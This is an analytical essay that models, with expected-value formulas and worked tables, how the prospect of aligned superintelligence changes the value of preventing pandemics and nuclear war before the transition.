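# The value of preventing pandemics and nuclear war before aligned superintelligence

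## The argument and the quantities it depends on

Pandemics and nuclear war could kill a great many people and, in the worst cases, end humanity. Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. Many of the people who work to prevent these dangers now also expect AI to overtake human ability in nearly every field, possibly within years, and to reshape the world. If they are right, funders of vaccine research or arms control have to ask whether their money does more or less good than it would in a world without advanced AI.

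Two intuitions give opposite answers about how much prevention matters. The first is that if the transition comes soon and changes everything, there are fewer years in which a pandemic or a war could strike first, so preventing one matters less. A commenter on the online essay *Near-term focus, robustness, and flow-through effects* reasoned this way about nuclear war, and so looked only about 20 years ahead when comparing alternative food supplies for a disaster with work on AI.

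The other intuition is that a catastrophe just before the transition would forfeit everything a good transition could bring. Siméon Campos and Amber Dawn Ace argue in *Longtermists Should Work on AI* that nearly all the people who care most about the far future should move into AI. The first reply to their essay points out that lowering the risk of extinction before human-level AI also raises the chance that someone builds it.

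Both intuitions can be right, because the value of prevention depends on the probability of a catastrophe before the transition (the point about time) multiplied by how much it would destroy (the point about stakes). Few people have tried to estimate that product. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that researchers had put significant effort into predicting when transformative AI would arrive, but apparently much less into studying how the date affects existential risk.

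### Why the future counts for so much

The point about stakes relies on expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A small change in the probability of an outcome of enormous value can therefore outweigh a certain but modest good.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many future lives depend on settling space. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about ten trillion stars, and that each could support ten billion people. The supercluster could then support 10²³ people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the estimated loss rises to 10³⁸ lives per century of delay. Bostrom concluded that never settling the supercluster would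 be far worse than settling it late, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or avoid lasts years or decades. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The argument assumes that the value of lives roughly adds up and does not fade much with distance in time, but it does not require strict utilitarianism. A forum wiki entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from failed rather than delayed expansion, which is the kind of loss a pre-transition catastrophe would cause.

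A vast possible future is worth little in expectation, though, if humanity is unlikely to survive long enough to have it. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, introduces the idea of existential security, a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Michael Aird's *What is existential security?* collects the main passages. Ord uses simple arithmetic to show why the risk must stay low. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord distinguishes preserving humanity's potential, by getting through the immediate dangers, from protecting it, by building safeguards that last.

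Preventing a pandemic in the next twenty years helps preserve humanity's future, but how much it achieves depends on whether anyone manages to protect that future from later risks. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018), which builds on Ord's models, makes the general point that the lower the total risk after some date, the more valuable it is to reduce the risk before that date.

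Aligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans that reliably acts on good or intended goals, might protect civilisation from other existential threats. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* describes a view it considers fairly common among people worried about AI. On this view, aligned AI would by definition pose no threat itself, would most likely deal with the other existential threats, and would let civilisation spread beyond the Earth. Rethink Priorities gives a low probability to all three being true. But even an improbable outcome can matter in an expected-value calculation, which is one reason to make the calculation explicit.

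### The general formula

Suppose that humanity either dies out before the transition or reaches it, and that the transition then goes either well or badly. Five quantities describe the situation:

- p, the exposure: the total chance of a terminal catastrophe before the transition, leaving aside an AI takeover
- a, the chance that the transition goes well, given that humanity reaches it
- V_A, the expected value of the future after aligned AI
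- V_M, its expected value after misaligned AI, which pursues goals nobody intended
- V_E, the expected value of whatever happens on Earth and beyond after humanity's extinction

The expected value of the future is then

(1 − p)[aV_A + (1 − a)V_M] + pV_E

and lowering p by an amount d adds

d[aV_A + (1 − a)V_M − V_E].

The expression in the last bracket is the stake, meaning the expected value lost if humanity went extinct before the transition, net of anything valuable that would arise anyway. The formula leaves out the good that prevention does for people in the years before the transition. It also assumes that the work changes only p, which is a real simplification. The commenter who looked 20 years ahead also thought that a nuclear war short of collapse might lead to worse values in the AI that people eventually build. That would lower a, so preventing such a war would be worth more than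 its effect on p alone.

The word "terminal" in the definition of p excludes many catastrophes. Replying to the comment on his essay, Campos held that AI is the only danger that could kill everyone. He stressed that killing 99% of people is far from killing all of them, citing an argument that a population of around 1,000 could be enough for humanity to recover. Another commenter put the chance of extinction from biological causes by 2045 at substantially more than 1 in 10,000, and a third noted that a collapse can count as terminal without killing everyone. If a collapse has a one in ten chance of permanently preventing a great future, a tenth of its probability belongs in p. Much of the disagreement over whether pandemic work competes with AI work is about what counts as terminal, and a larger V_A would not resolve it.

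A forecast of when AI will arrive is also not enough to determine p. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI increases biological danger until it is powerful enough to eliminate that danger. The last few years before the transition could then be the most dangerous, and shortening the wait by ten low-risk years would barely change p. The essay also connects p with a, because a short gap between AI that speeds up biological research and AI that controls everything keeps the biological danger small but leaves little time to solve alignment. On this account, someone who expects a slow transition should use a higher p and a higher a than someone who expects a fast one.

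V_A is an average over everything that can still happen after a good transition, so it already allows for later catastrophes and for futures that turn out small or disappointing. Sittler criticises a cruder formula, which following Ord he calls the trivial model, that multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by one minus the total risk of extinction. He argues that hardly anyone has an intuitive grasp of either number, and that people may mistakenly use this century's risk instead of the total. The same mistake is possible here, because the chance of an engineered pandemic before the transition goes into p, while the chance of ruin a thousand years later goes into V_A.

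People often set V_M to zero or treat it as equal to V_E. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives a reason to distinguish them. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a barely habitable planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably carry on, and might build a civilisation of their own and settle the cosmos. If that civilisation had value, reaching the transition at all would be worth more than the aligned outcome alone suggests. V_E need not be zero either, since another intelligent species might arise on Earth or elsewhere.

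### A worked example

Let v be the value of one century of human life at its present scale. If no transition ever comes and humanity faces a 20% risk of existential catastrophe in every future century, the future is worth only 4v, according to the philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, because each century is less likely to arrive than the one before. At a risk of 0.1% per century, the future is worth 999v.

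Thorstad explicitly leaves AI out of his paper. We can add it by assuming that an aligned transition would lower the risk from 20% to 0.1% per century, which makes V_A 999v, and that the chance of an aligned transition, a, is 0.5. If V_M and V_E are zero, the stake is half of 999v, or about 500v. It was 4v without a transition, so the multiplier is about 125.

Now lower p by 0.1 percentage points, from 3% to 2.9%, say. Without a transition that is worth 0.004v, the equivalent of about five months of human life at its present scale. With a transition ahead it is worth about 0.5v, or fifty years. (Thorstad's formula would give 0.005v for the case without a transition, because he also counts the century in which the danger falls.)

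The multiplier depends on the assumptions about V_A and a. If aligned AI brought the risk down to 1% per century instead of 0.1%, V_A would be 99v and the multiplier about 12. If the risk stayed at 20% after a good transition, V_A would be 4v, the stake 2v and the multiplier one half. In that case the prospect of AI makes preventing a pandemic less valuable, because half the time humanity would escape the pandemic but lose everything to misaligned AI soon afterward. The argument about stakes therefore requires more than a dramatic transition. With these numbers, aV_A has to exceed 4v, which at even odds of success means a post-transition risk below about 11% per century.

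### Absolute and proportional cuts

A fixed cut of 0.1 percentage points is convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show how hard the cut is to achieve. If p is 1 in 10,000, a cut of 0.1 points is impossible because it is ten times p. For judging real projects, it may be more sensible to value a proportional cut, such as reducing p by a tenth. A proportional cut f lowers p by fp, so its value is fp times the stake.

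If risk is constant over time, the value of reducing it depends heavily on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the risk. Thorstad finds that cutting this century's risk by a given number of percentage points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%, because a safer world has a longer future to protect. But halving the risk is worth the same whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. Sittler reports Ord's explanation that lower risk lengthens the future but also makes each percentage point of risk harder to remove, and that the two effects exactly cancel.

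The cancellation depends on the risk staying the same forever. With a transition, p describes the dangers beforehand and V_A accounts for the later risk. The two can vary independently, so a high p no longer implies a short future. In the formula, the value of a proportional cut therefore rises with the exposure, and halving the exposure halves that value, which is consistent with the intuition about time.

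The running example, in which a danger strikes at a steady rate of 20% per century, shows how the two intuitions trade off. With no transition, removing a tenth of the exposure over a full century cuts the risk by two percentage points, which is worth 0.08v. If the transition comes after 20 years, the exposure is only 4.4%, but removing a tenth of it is worth about 2.2v, or 27 times as much. The shorter window thus reduces the gain from higher stakes from 125-fold to 27-fold. To cancel that gain completely, the transition would have to be less than nine months away. This result depends heavily on the assumed post-transition risk of 0.1%. If that risk is 1%, the break-even point is a little over seven years, and many people now expect the transition sooner than that.

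This comparison also assumes that the effects of prevention work would otherwise have lasted a century. A treaty or a research institution might come close. But a stockpile of protective masks that perishes after ten years loses no value if the transition comes in year twenty. The intuition about time therefore weakens the case for slow, durable projects much more than the case for quick ones.

The value of a proportional cut in risk depends on p multiplied by a. If slow transitions bring both greater exposure (a higher p) and a better chance of alignment (a higher a), multiplying the average p by the average a underestimates this value. Most of the value of pandemic prevention would then lie in the slow scenarios.

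### Alignment work gains from the same factor

None of this shows that pandemic prevention beats work on AI. Raising a by an amount e, which is what successful alignment work does, adds

e(1 − p)(V_A − V_M)

to the expected value of the future. In the running example, raising a by 0.1 percentage points is worth just under 1v when p is small, about twice as much as an equal cut in p. V_A multiplies both figures as long as V_M and V_E are zero. If V_A were a million times larger, both would be a million times larger and alignment work would still come out about two to one ahead, point for point. An argument from the size of the future can therefore multiply the value of pandemic work without moving it past alignment work in a ranking. It does move pandemic work up against anything whose value owes nothing to V_A, such as relieving poverty over the next ten years for the sake of the people relieved.

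The choice between the two depends on how many points a person can shift. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice* compares the options by multiplying the size of each risk by how much a given person could do about it, and the value of the future does not appear in the comparison. The post cites Ord's estimates, in which the risk from AI is about three times the risk from biology. On those numbers, a biologist should stay in biology if the share of the biological risk they could remove is more than three times the share of the AI risk they could remove. This does not account for the factor of (1 − p)/a between a point of p and a point of a. If the AI risk is hundreds of times larger, as Campos and Ace seem to believe, hardly anyone will have a large enough advantage in biology to outweigh the difference.

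V_M is the term that could change the order. If a civilisation run by misaligned AI were worth as much as one run by aligned AI, V_A − V_M would be zero and alignment work would add nothing to the long-run total, though it might still save everyone alive at the time. A cut of 0.1 points in p would be worth a full 1v, because the long-run total would depend only on reaching the transition.

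## Nuclear war before superintelligence: fewer years at risk, more at stake

Nuclear war is a convenient first case because forecasters often give it a fixed chance per year, which makes the effect of a shorter window easy to calculate. In *CERI SRF 22 nuclear risk stream*, Will Aldred, the nuclear risk coordinator of a 2022 summer research fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, explained his claim that shorter AI timelines make direct work on nuclear risk less important. He assumed a 0.5% chance of nuclear conflict per year. If transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) is 50 years away, the chance of a nuclear conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is 7%. He thought the same reasoning applied to asteroids, engineered pandemics and every other danger outside AI.

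Many forecasts are now shorter than either of Aldred's, and the one he used as his short case is now close to a cautious forecast. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. If those dates mark the transition, Aldred's rate gives about a 2% chance of nuclear conflict beforehand on Patel's forecast and about 7% on Erdil's.

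All these figures are chances of nuclear conflict, and most nuclear conflicts would probably not end humanity. The exposure, p, should include only those that would. Their share of all conflicts hardly affects the comparison between dates. Moving the transition from 50 years away to 15 divides p by 3.06 if every conflict would end humanity, and by at most 3.33 if very few would.

The 0.5% is a reasonable guess for a full-scale war. The two models in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) use average rates of about 0.6% and 0.5% per year for a full-scale war between Russia and the United States, and the 0.6% counts only wars that begin when one side wrongly believes it is under attack. The rate is higher if any use of a nuclear weapon in war counts. *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* uses a January 2024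 forecast of a 29% chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war before 2050, or 1.3% per year. At that rate, Aldred's 22% and 7% would become 48% and 18%.

Aldred acknowledged that his calculation treats the risk in each year as independent. That isn't quite right if nobody knows the true rate, because a world that has gone decades without a nuclear war probably had a low yearly risk all along. Sandberg's model starts from a spread of possible rates averaging 0.7% in 2022. Taken at face value, that spread implies a chance of war over n years of n/(142 + n), or 26% over 50 years and just under 10% over 15. Shortening the period from 50 years to 15 then reduces the exposure by a factor of 2.7 instead of 3.06, so the discount for an early transition is slightly smaller.

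### Early, late or never

David Denkenberger, the lead author of the paper on resilient foods, was the commenter who looked only about 20 years ahead because early AI would shorten the period of nuclear danger. In that older exchange, he argued that preventing nuclear war could have overwhelming value. If existential risk is 0.1% per year, humanity can expect to last 1,000 years, and halving the risk adds only another 1,000. Safe AI and settling the galaxy might add billions of years, which would be lost if civilisation never recovered from a nuclear war.

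Another participant did not dispute this but pointed out that the argument gives nuclear war overwhelming importance only if someone later develops safe AI or finds another way to cut the background risk massively. The choice between nuclear work and AI safety would therefore depend heavily on AI timelines, the participant added, which had not seemed relevant to nuclear war before. Denkenberger accepted this, though he thought settling the galaxy might reduce the background risk even without safe AI.

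Aldred and Denkenberger reached different conclusions partly because they compared different things. Aldred compared an early transition with a late one. If AI is equally likely to be aligned in both cases, the stake is the same, about 500v in the running example, and only the number of years at risk differs. If we assume for simplicity that every conflict is terminal, removing a tenth of the nuclear danger is worth about 11v if the transition is 50 years away and 3.6v if it is 15 years away. A larger V_A would raise both values in proportion, so the early case would still be worth about a third as much as the late one. If an early transition also lowers a, by leaving less time for alignment research, that fraction is even smaller.

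Denkenberger's argument compares a future with an aligned transition to one without, so the stake changes as well as the years at risk. If prevention work lasts 50 years and no transition ever comes, the exposure is 22% and the stake only 4v, so removing a tenth of the danger is worth 0.09v. If a transition comes in 15 years, removing a tenth is worth 3.6v, about 41 times as much, even though the work has less than a third as many years to take effect.

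The prospect of AI raises the value of prevention whenever the multiplier is larger than the factor by which the exposure falls. With V₀ for the value of the future without a transition, and with V_M and V_E at zero as before, the condition is

aV_A / V₀ > 3.06.

In the running example a is 0.5 and V₀ is 4v, so V_A has to exceed 24.5v. A future with a constant risk r per century is worth (1 − r)/r centuries of human life, which means r has to be below about 3.9%. The running example assumes 0.1%, far below the limit. But the limit itself moves a great deal with the other two assumptions:

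| Risk per century without a transition | Highest post-transition risk if a = 0.1 | If a = 0.5 | If a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 0.17% | 0.85% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.3% |

Someone who thinks the world would be fairly safe without AI therefore has to expect a great deal of aligned AI before the reversal goes through. Pessimists about the world without AI need much less. An earlier date also tightens the condition. If the transition comes in four years, the exposure falls by a factor of 11, and the limit in the running example drops from 3.9% to about 1.1% per century. (Whether aligned AI would lower the risk at all is a separate question.)

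Both comparisons can matter to a funder deciding what to do this year. Learning that AI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2040 is a reason to value long-lasting nuclear work less. But if the funder had assumed AI would never arrive, learning that it will may be a reason to value the same work far more.

### How long the protection lasts

An early transition mainly reduces the value of durable work, as section 1 noted. A negotiator who defuses a crisis this year lowers this year's risk, and protects the same number of years whether AI arrives in 15 years or 50. If anything, this work is worth slightly more if AI arrives sooner, because a civilisation that survives this year then has fewer dangerous years left.

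The date of the transition matters more for longer-lasting projects. The table shows the chance that a nuclear conflict happens before the transition and while a project is still useful, using Aldred's estimate of 0.5% per year.

| The project stays useful for | No transition | Transition in 50 years | In 15 years | In 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
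| 75 years | 31% | 22% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The lifetimes of 20 and 75 years are the averages that Denkenberger and colleagues assume for planning and research on resilient foods. The 75-year figure is Sandberg's and reflects how slowly industry replaces its equipment. Moving the transition from 50 years away to 15 removes only a quarter of the danger that a 20-year project could address, but two thirds of the danger that a 75-year project could address.

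The paper says that advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of resilient foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology for surviving a failed harvest. It recommends spending most of the money within a few years, since a catastrophe could happen at any time. The case for spending early is stronger if the transition is near, but a four-year window also leaves little time for research to produce anything governments could use. Projects that need a decade of development fare worse than the table suggests, because it assumes they work from the first day.

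The paper also compares resilient foods with AI safety. It measures both as a share of the same long-run potential, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of the future. On its figures, the hundred-millionth dollar spent on resilient foods does three to six times as much good as another dollar spent on AI safety. This result depends on inputs chosen in 2022, including an average of 16% for total existential risk over the next century, about a quarter of it from AI. An estimate of AI risk several times higher could easily reverse the ranking, whatever the future is worth.

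### If the transition is not a clean break

Michael Aird replied that he agreed with nearly everything Aldred had written. He was less sure that the world after the transition would be so different that earlier dangers, and earlier work on them, would stop mattering. He thought this assumption was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but not 99% likely to be almost entirely true.

Aird quoted a comment he had written in February 2021 to Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines. He had asked whether, if AI transforms the world between 2050 and 2060, work done now to improve how institutions make decisions could still do predictable good after 2060, apart from any effect on the transition itself. Countries, religions and political systems survived the industrial revolution. People who campaigned for democracy or against slavery before it had good effects afterwards that they could probably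 have predicted. Aird suspected that some people were assuming a much sharper break than the definition of transformative AI requires.

If he is right, the discount for early AI is too large. If the transition comes in year 15, a treaty that would last 50 years might still restrain governments for 35 years afterward. The formula counts the benefit in the first 15 years as a lower p and the later benefit as a higher V_A.

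But the same continuity makes the future after the transition less secure. If the annual chance of nuclear conflict stays at 0.5% and a tenth of conflicts are terminal, nuclear war alone would contribute a risk of nearly 5% per century, above the 3.9% limit. On these numbers, if the world after the transition still needed arms control in the way ours does, it would be too dangerous for the prospect of AI to raise the value of arms control today.

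V_A is an expected value, so the safer of the two possibilities can dominate it even if that possibility is unlikely. If an aligned transition is equally likely to bring the risk down to 0.1% per century or leave it at 20%, V_A is about 500v, some 20 times the value required for the reversal. A sceptic would have to put the chance of the safe outcome below about 2% to undo the reversal. Aird's doubt therefore noticeably weakens Aldred's discount but has little effect on Denkenberger's argument, at least for anyone willing to let an unlikely but enormous benefit dominate the calculation.

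### Dangers that build up and dangers that arrive at once

Aldred's reasoning works best for risks that build up steadily. Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks, also called transition risks. A state risk, such as the risk from asteroids or nuclear arsenals, comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition and accumulates for as long as that condition lasts. A step risk comes with a particular event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and spikes during or soon after it.

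McAleese uses Ord's estimates to compare state risks with the risk from AI. Ord puts the existential risk over a century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and for all natural risks together. These state risks add up to about 0.003% per year. McAleese guesses that each extra year of alignment research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, or about 300 times as much. This rough guess assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe from a superintelligence built in 2022 and steady progress on alignment over 50 years. But the gap is so large that state risks alone provide almost no reason to build superintelligence sooner.

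The dangers from future technology are much larger. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 this century. Adding other human-made risks, including unforeseen ones, brings the total to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese treats these as step risks, for which the order of events matters more than the number of years. Suppose a new laboratory method will create a one-time 3% chance of a terminal pandemic ten years from now. Humanity faces that 3% risk whether the transition comes in 15 years or 50, so Aldred's discount is zero. If an aligned transition comes in four years, humanity may never have to face the danger without superintelligence's help, and the discount is 100%.

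Biological risk probably depends partly on time, because each year in which many people can make a dangerous pathogen adds to the danger. But if AI makes the last years before the transition the most dangerous for pandemics, a biosecurity funder who halves an estimate of pandemic risk because AI timelines have halved could seriously underestimate the risk.

AI may similarly raise the risk of nuclear war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that rapid AI progress could upset the current balance between nuclear powers through commitment problems, private information and irrational decisions. For instance, a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead may not trust the rival's promise to leave it alone, and may prefer to fight while it still can.

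For a 15-year window to be as dangerous as 50 years at 0.5% a year, the yearly risk would have to average about 1.7%. In a four-year window it would have to average about 6%, which seems high even for a tense period. A smaller spike would still narrow the gap. If the approach of superintelligence adds a one-off 5% chance of nuclear conflict, regardless of when the transition happens, the total risk is 26% for a transition in 50 years and 12% for one in 15. The 50-year wait is then about twice as dangerous as the 15-year wait, instead of three times.

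### How much nuclear war adds to extinction risk

Researchers disagree far more about how much of humanity's long-run potential a full-scale nuclear war would destroy than about the date of the transition. Denkenberger and colleagues put the first question to 32 researchers on global catastrophes. Only a quarter replied, including two of the paper's authors, and their average answer was 42%. Sandberg's estimate was 7%.

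*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* estimates the extinction risk at about 6 in a trillion per year. It combines a very low base rate from past wars with three estimates: a 1.3% yearly chance of a nuclear detonation, a 4.2% chance that the resulting war leaves the world short of food, and a one in a million chance that such a shortage ends humanity. Much of the result depends on the last number, which comes from the typical million-year lifespan of a mammal species. That lifespan is weak evidence about what would happen to an industrial civilisation after its harvests failed.

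A commenter on the same essay agreed that direct extinction is a poor reason to focus on nuclear war, but thought the essay underrated the wider damage, including a collapse of international cooperation, the loss of some of the better features of liberal democracy, and the release of other weapons such as engineered pathogens. In the running example, a war that humanity survived but that cut a from 0.5 to 0.4 would lose about 100v, as much as a one in five chance of extinction.

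Multiplying the yearly chance of war by the loss it would cause gives a rough expected loss per year for each set of estimates. The figures from the resilient-foods paper somewhat overstate p because they include harm from worse values ending up in later AI.

| Source of the estimate | Loss per year | Exposure over 4 years | Over 15 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | 0.25% | 1.0% | 3.7% | 12% |
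| Sandberg | 0.035% | 0.14% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Ord | 0.001% | 0.004% | 0.015% | 0.05% |

In the running example, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.5v whether the transition is four, 15 or 50 years away, but the date changes how hard the cut is to achieve. On the survey's figures, it requires removing about 3% of the nuclear danger if the transition is 15 years away and 10% if it is four. On Sandberg's figures, it requires removing about 20% over 15 years or around 70% over four. On Ord's figures, nuclear work cannot achieve the cut on any of these dates, because the total nuclear danger before the transition is less than 0.1 points.

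## Models in which risk is high now and low later

In the running example, a cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth about 0.5v because aligned AI reduces existential risk from 20% to 0.1% per century. Several published models show how such a fall affects the value of prevention, and most build on unpublished work by Ord. Sittler set out the arithmetic in 2018, starting with a world in which the risk never falls, where prevention turns out to be worth surprisingly little.

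Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. Humanity then survives this century with probability 1 − r(1 − f), and each later century with probability 1 − r. The expected number of centuries it completes is

[1 − r(1 − f)] × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …]

The second bracket adds up to 1/r, so the total is 1/r − 1 + f. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk therefore adds f centuries to humanity's expected survival, whatever r is. Halving this century's risk raises expected survival from 1 century to 1.5 if the risk is 50% per century, and from 99 centuries to 99.5 if it is 1%.

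Ord concluded that there is "no sweet spot" between high risk and low. He still thought an extra half-century of civilisation could be very valuable, but no more valuable than one might expect of something so hard to achieve. Halving a century's risk might require people to give up new technologies or live with much heavier surveillance.

### What a fall in risk adds

Sittler then considers an example in which the risk is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% per century after that. In this example, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds about 39f centuries, so halving it adds almost twenty centuries, compared with half a century when the risk stays constant.

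Most of the gain comes from a better chance of reaching the safe period. Humanity has a 35% chance of surviving all ten dangerous centuries, and this would rise by about 3.9 percentage points, to 39%, if this century carried no risk. A civilisation that reaches safety can expect to last roughly another 1,000 centuries, so the increase adds about 39 centuries to humanity's expected future.

Cutting a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points, or a hundredth, adds one year to humanity's expected survival if the risk otherwise stays at 10% forever. If the risk falls a thousand years from now, the same cut adds 39 years. So even a fall that distant makes prevention now more valuable.

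### The time of perils

*High risk, low reward* turns the same reasoning into a general formula. Its Simple Model, the source of the 4v and 999v in the running example, assumes that every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth fv, which is Sittler's result with a value attached to each century.

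Thorstad next considers the "time of perils", a phrase he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through a limited period. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ V_SAFE

where

- N is the number of dangerous centuries, including this one
- r is the risk in each dangerous century
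- r_l is the risk per century afterwards
- V_SAFE is the value of the safe period to a civilisation that reaches it, equal to v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and never exceeds fv. The second term usually determines the result. In it, fr is the percentage-point reduction in this century's risk, (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and V_SAFE is the value of the future after them.

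Thorstad works out the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(The paper's text gives 160 centuries of value for two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, but both the table and the formula give 16.)

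If the risk never fell, the same action would be worth 0.1v. With 50 dangerous centuries it is still worth only 0.1v, even if near-perfect safety follows, because almost no civilisation survives that long. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The first is in danger for a weekend and has good reason to spend heavily on surviving, since a long life may follow. The second is in danger for a year, will almost certainly die whatever happens this weekend, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

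Each extra dangerous century reduces the main term by a fifth. With a later risk of 0.1%, the safe period supplies most of the value only if the dangerous period lasts less than about 25 centuries. Making the later risk ten times lower raises that limit by only about ten centuries. The value therefore depends heavily on the length of the dangerous period, and AI forecasts are directly relevant to estimating that length.

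If AI ends the danger within this century, N is 1 and the formula shrinks to

fv × r/r_l

The gain, in units of v, is the fraction of present risk removed multiplied by the ratio of present risk to later risk. If risk is 20% now and 0.1% later, the ratio is 200, so removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 20v. Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points is worth 1v, compared with 0.005v if the risk never fell. The running example halves the 1v to 0.5v to allow for even odds that the transition goes well. If the 20% risk lasted two centuries and then reliably fell to 0.1%, the same cut would be worth 0.8v.

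If the dangerous period is short, a higher estimate of present risk can also strengthen the case for prevention. The value of a proportional cut doesn't depend on the level of risk when risk is constant, but it does in the time-of-perils formula, because r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with r until r reaches 1/N and then falls. A proportional cut is therefore always worth more at a higher risk if the danger ends this century, but if the danger lasts ten centuries, the cut is worth less at a risk of 20% per century than at 10%.

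Thorstad considers an action that lowers the risk by the same proportion, f, in every century forever. Its value is [f/(1 − f)] × v/r. At 20% risk per century, a permanent reduction of a tenth is worth only five ninths of v. Even a permanent reduction of nine tenths, to 2% per century, is worth 45v. If something else makes the world safe after this century, a one-off reduction of a tenth is worth nearly half as much as the permanent nine-tenths reduction.

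### When later centuries are worth more

The models so far give every century the same value, v. If population or welfare grows, later centuries are worth more, and so is the chance of reaching them. Thorstad considers two growth patterns under constant risk. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv/r. If value grows quadratically, so that the tenth century is worth a hundred times as much as the first, the same action is worth fv(2 − r)/r².

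At 20% risk per century, removing a tenth of the risk is worth 0.1v without growth, 0.5v with linear growth and 4.5v with quadratic growth. At 0.2% risk, linear growth makes it worth 50v and quadratic growth 49,950v. Growth adds much more value when risk is low because the most valuable centuries come late, and a civilisation facing a 20% risk every century seldom reaches them.

Sittler asks how fast the population would have to grow to offset the risk. If the risk is 10% per century, growth of 11% per century keeps the expected population constant. After 1,500 years the population would be about five times its present size, which the Earth might be able to support. By his formula, halving this century's risk would add about 0.8v over that period, although the paper prints a figure ten times as large. A gain of 0.8v is larger than the half-century gained in the model without growth, but it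 is not astronomical.

Space settlement could bring faster growth, because a civilisation that spreads in every direction at a steady speed fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, combines cubic growth and several other growth patterns with a fall in risk. He works in years instead of centuries and values an action that removes one ten-thousandth of a single year's risk. In his worked example, risk is about 0.22% per year, or 20% over the first century, and then about 1% per century. The table scales his results up to a cut of 0.1 percentage points.

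| Growth in the value of a century | Risk stays at 20% | Risk falls to 1% after a century | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045v | 0.08v | 18 |
| Linear | 0.025v | 8v | 330 |
| Quadratic | 0.22v | 1,600v | 7,300 |
| Cubic | 3v | 490,000v | 160,000 |
| Logistic | 1,600v | 77,000v | 48 |

Cubic growth and a fall in risk together raise the value of the cut far more than either does alone. Growth alone raises it to 3v, and a fall in risk alone raises it to 0.08v. Together they raise it to 490,000v, even with a later risk of 1% per century, ten times that in the running example. At that risk a civilisation lasts about 10,000 years on average, long enough for cubic growth to make a century worth a million times what it is worth now.

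Logistic growth starts slowly, takes off, and then levels out at a ceiling. Muñoz Morán suggests that transformative AI might cause this take-off within decades. Prevention is then valuable even if the risk stays high, because humanity can enjoy an enormous boom before going extinct. The fall in risk multiplies the value by only 48. But if the boom also depends on AI, the relevant comparison is between 77,000v, the value with both the boom and the fall in risk, and 0.0045v, the value with neither. That ratio is about 17 million and depends almost entirely on where Muñoz Morán put the ceiling.

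He also finds that prevention loses about a fifth of its value if a second dangerous century follows centuries of safety, much as Thorstad's formula implies. A gradual decline in risk, at the assumed rate, adds only about 5% to the value of prevention when there is no growth. Fifty years of protection are worth ten times as much as five, but 500 years are worth only 2.3 times as much as fifty, because the worst of the danger lasts just a hundred years.

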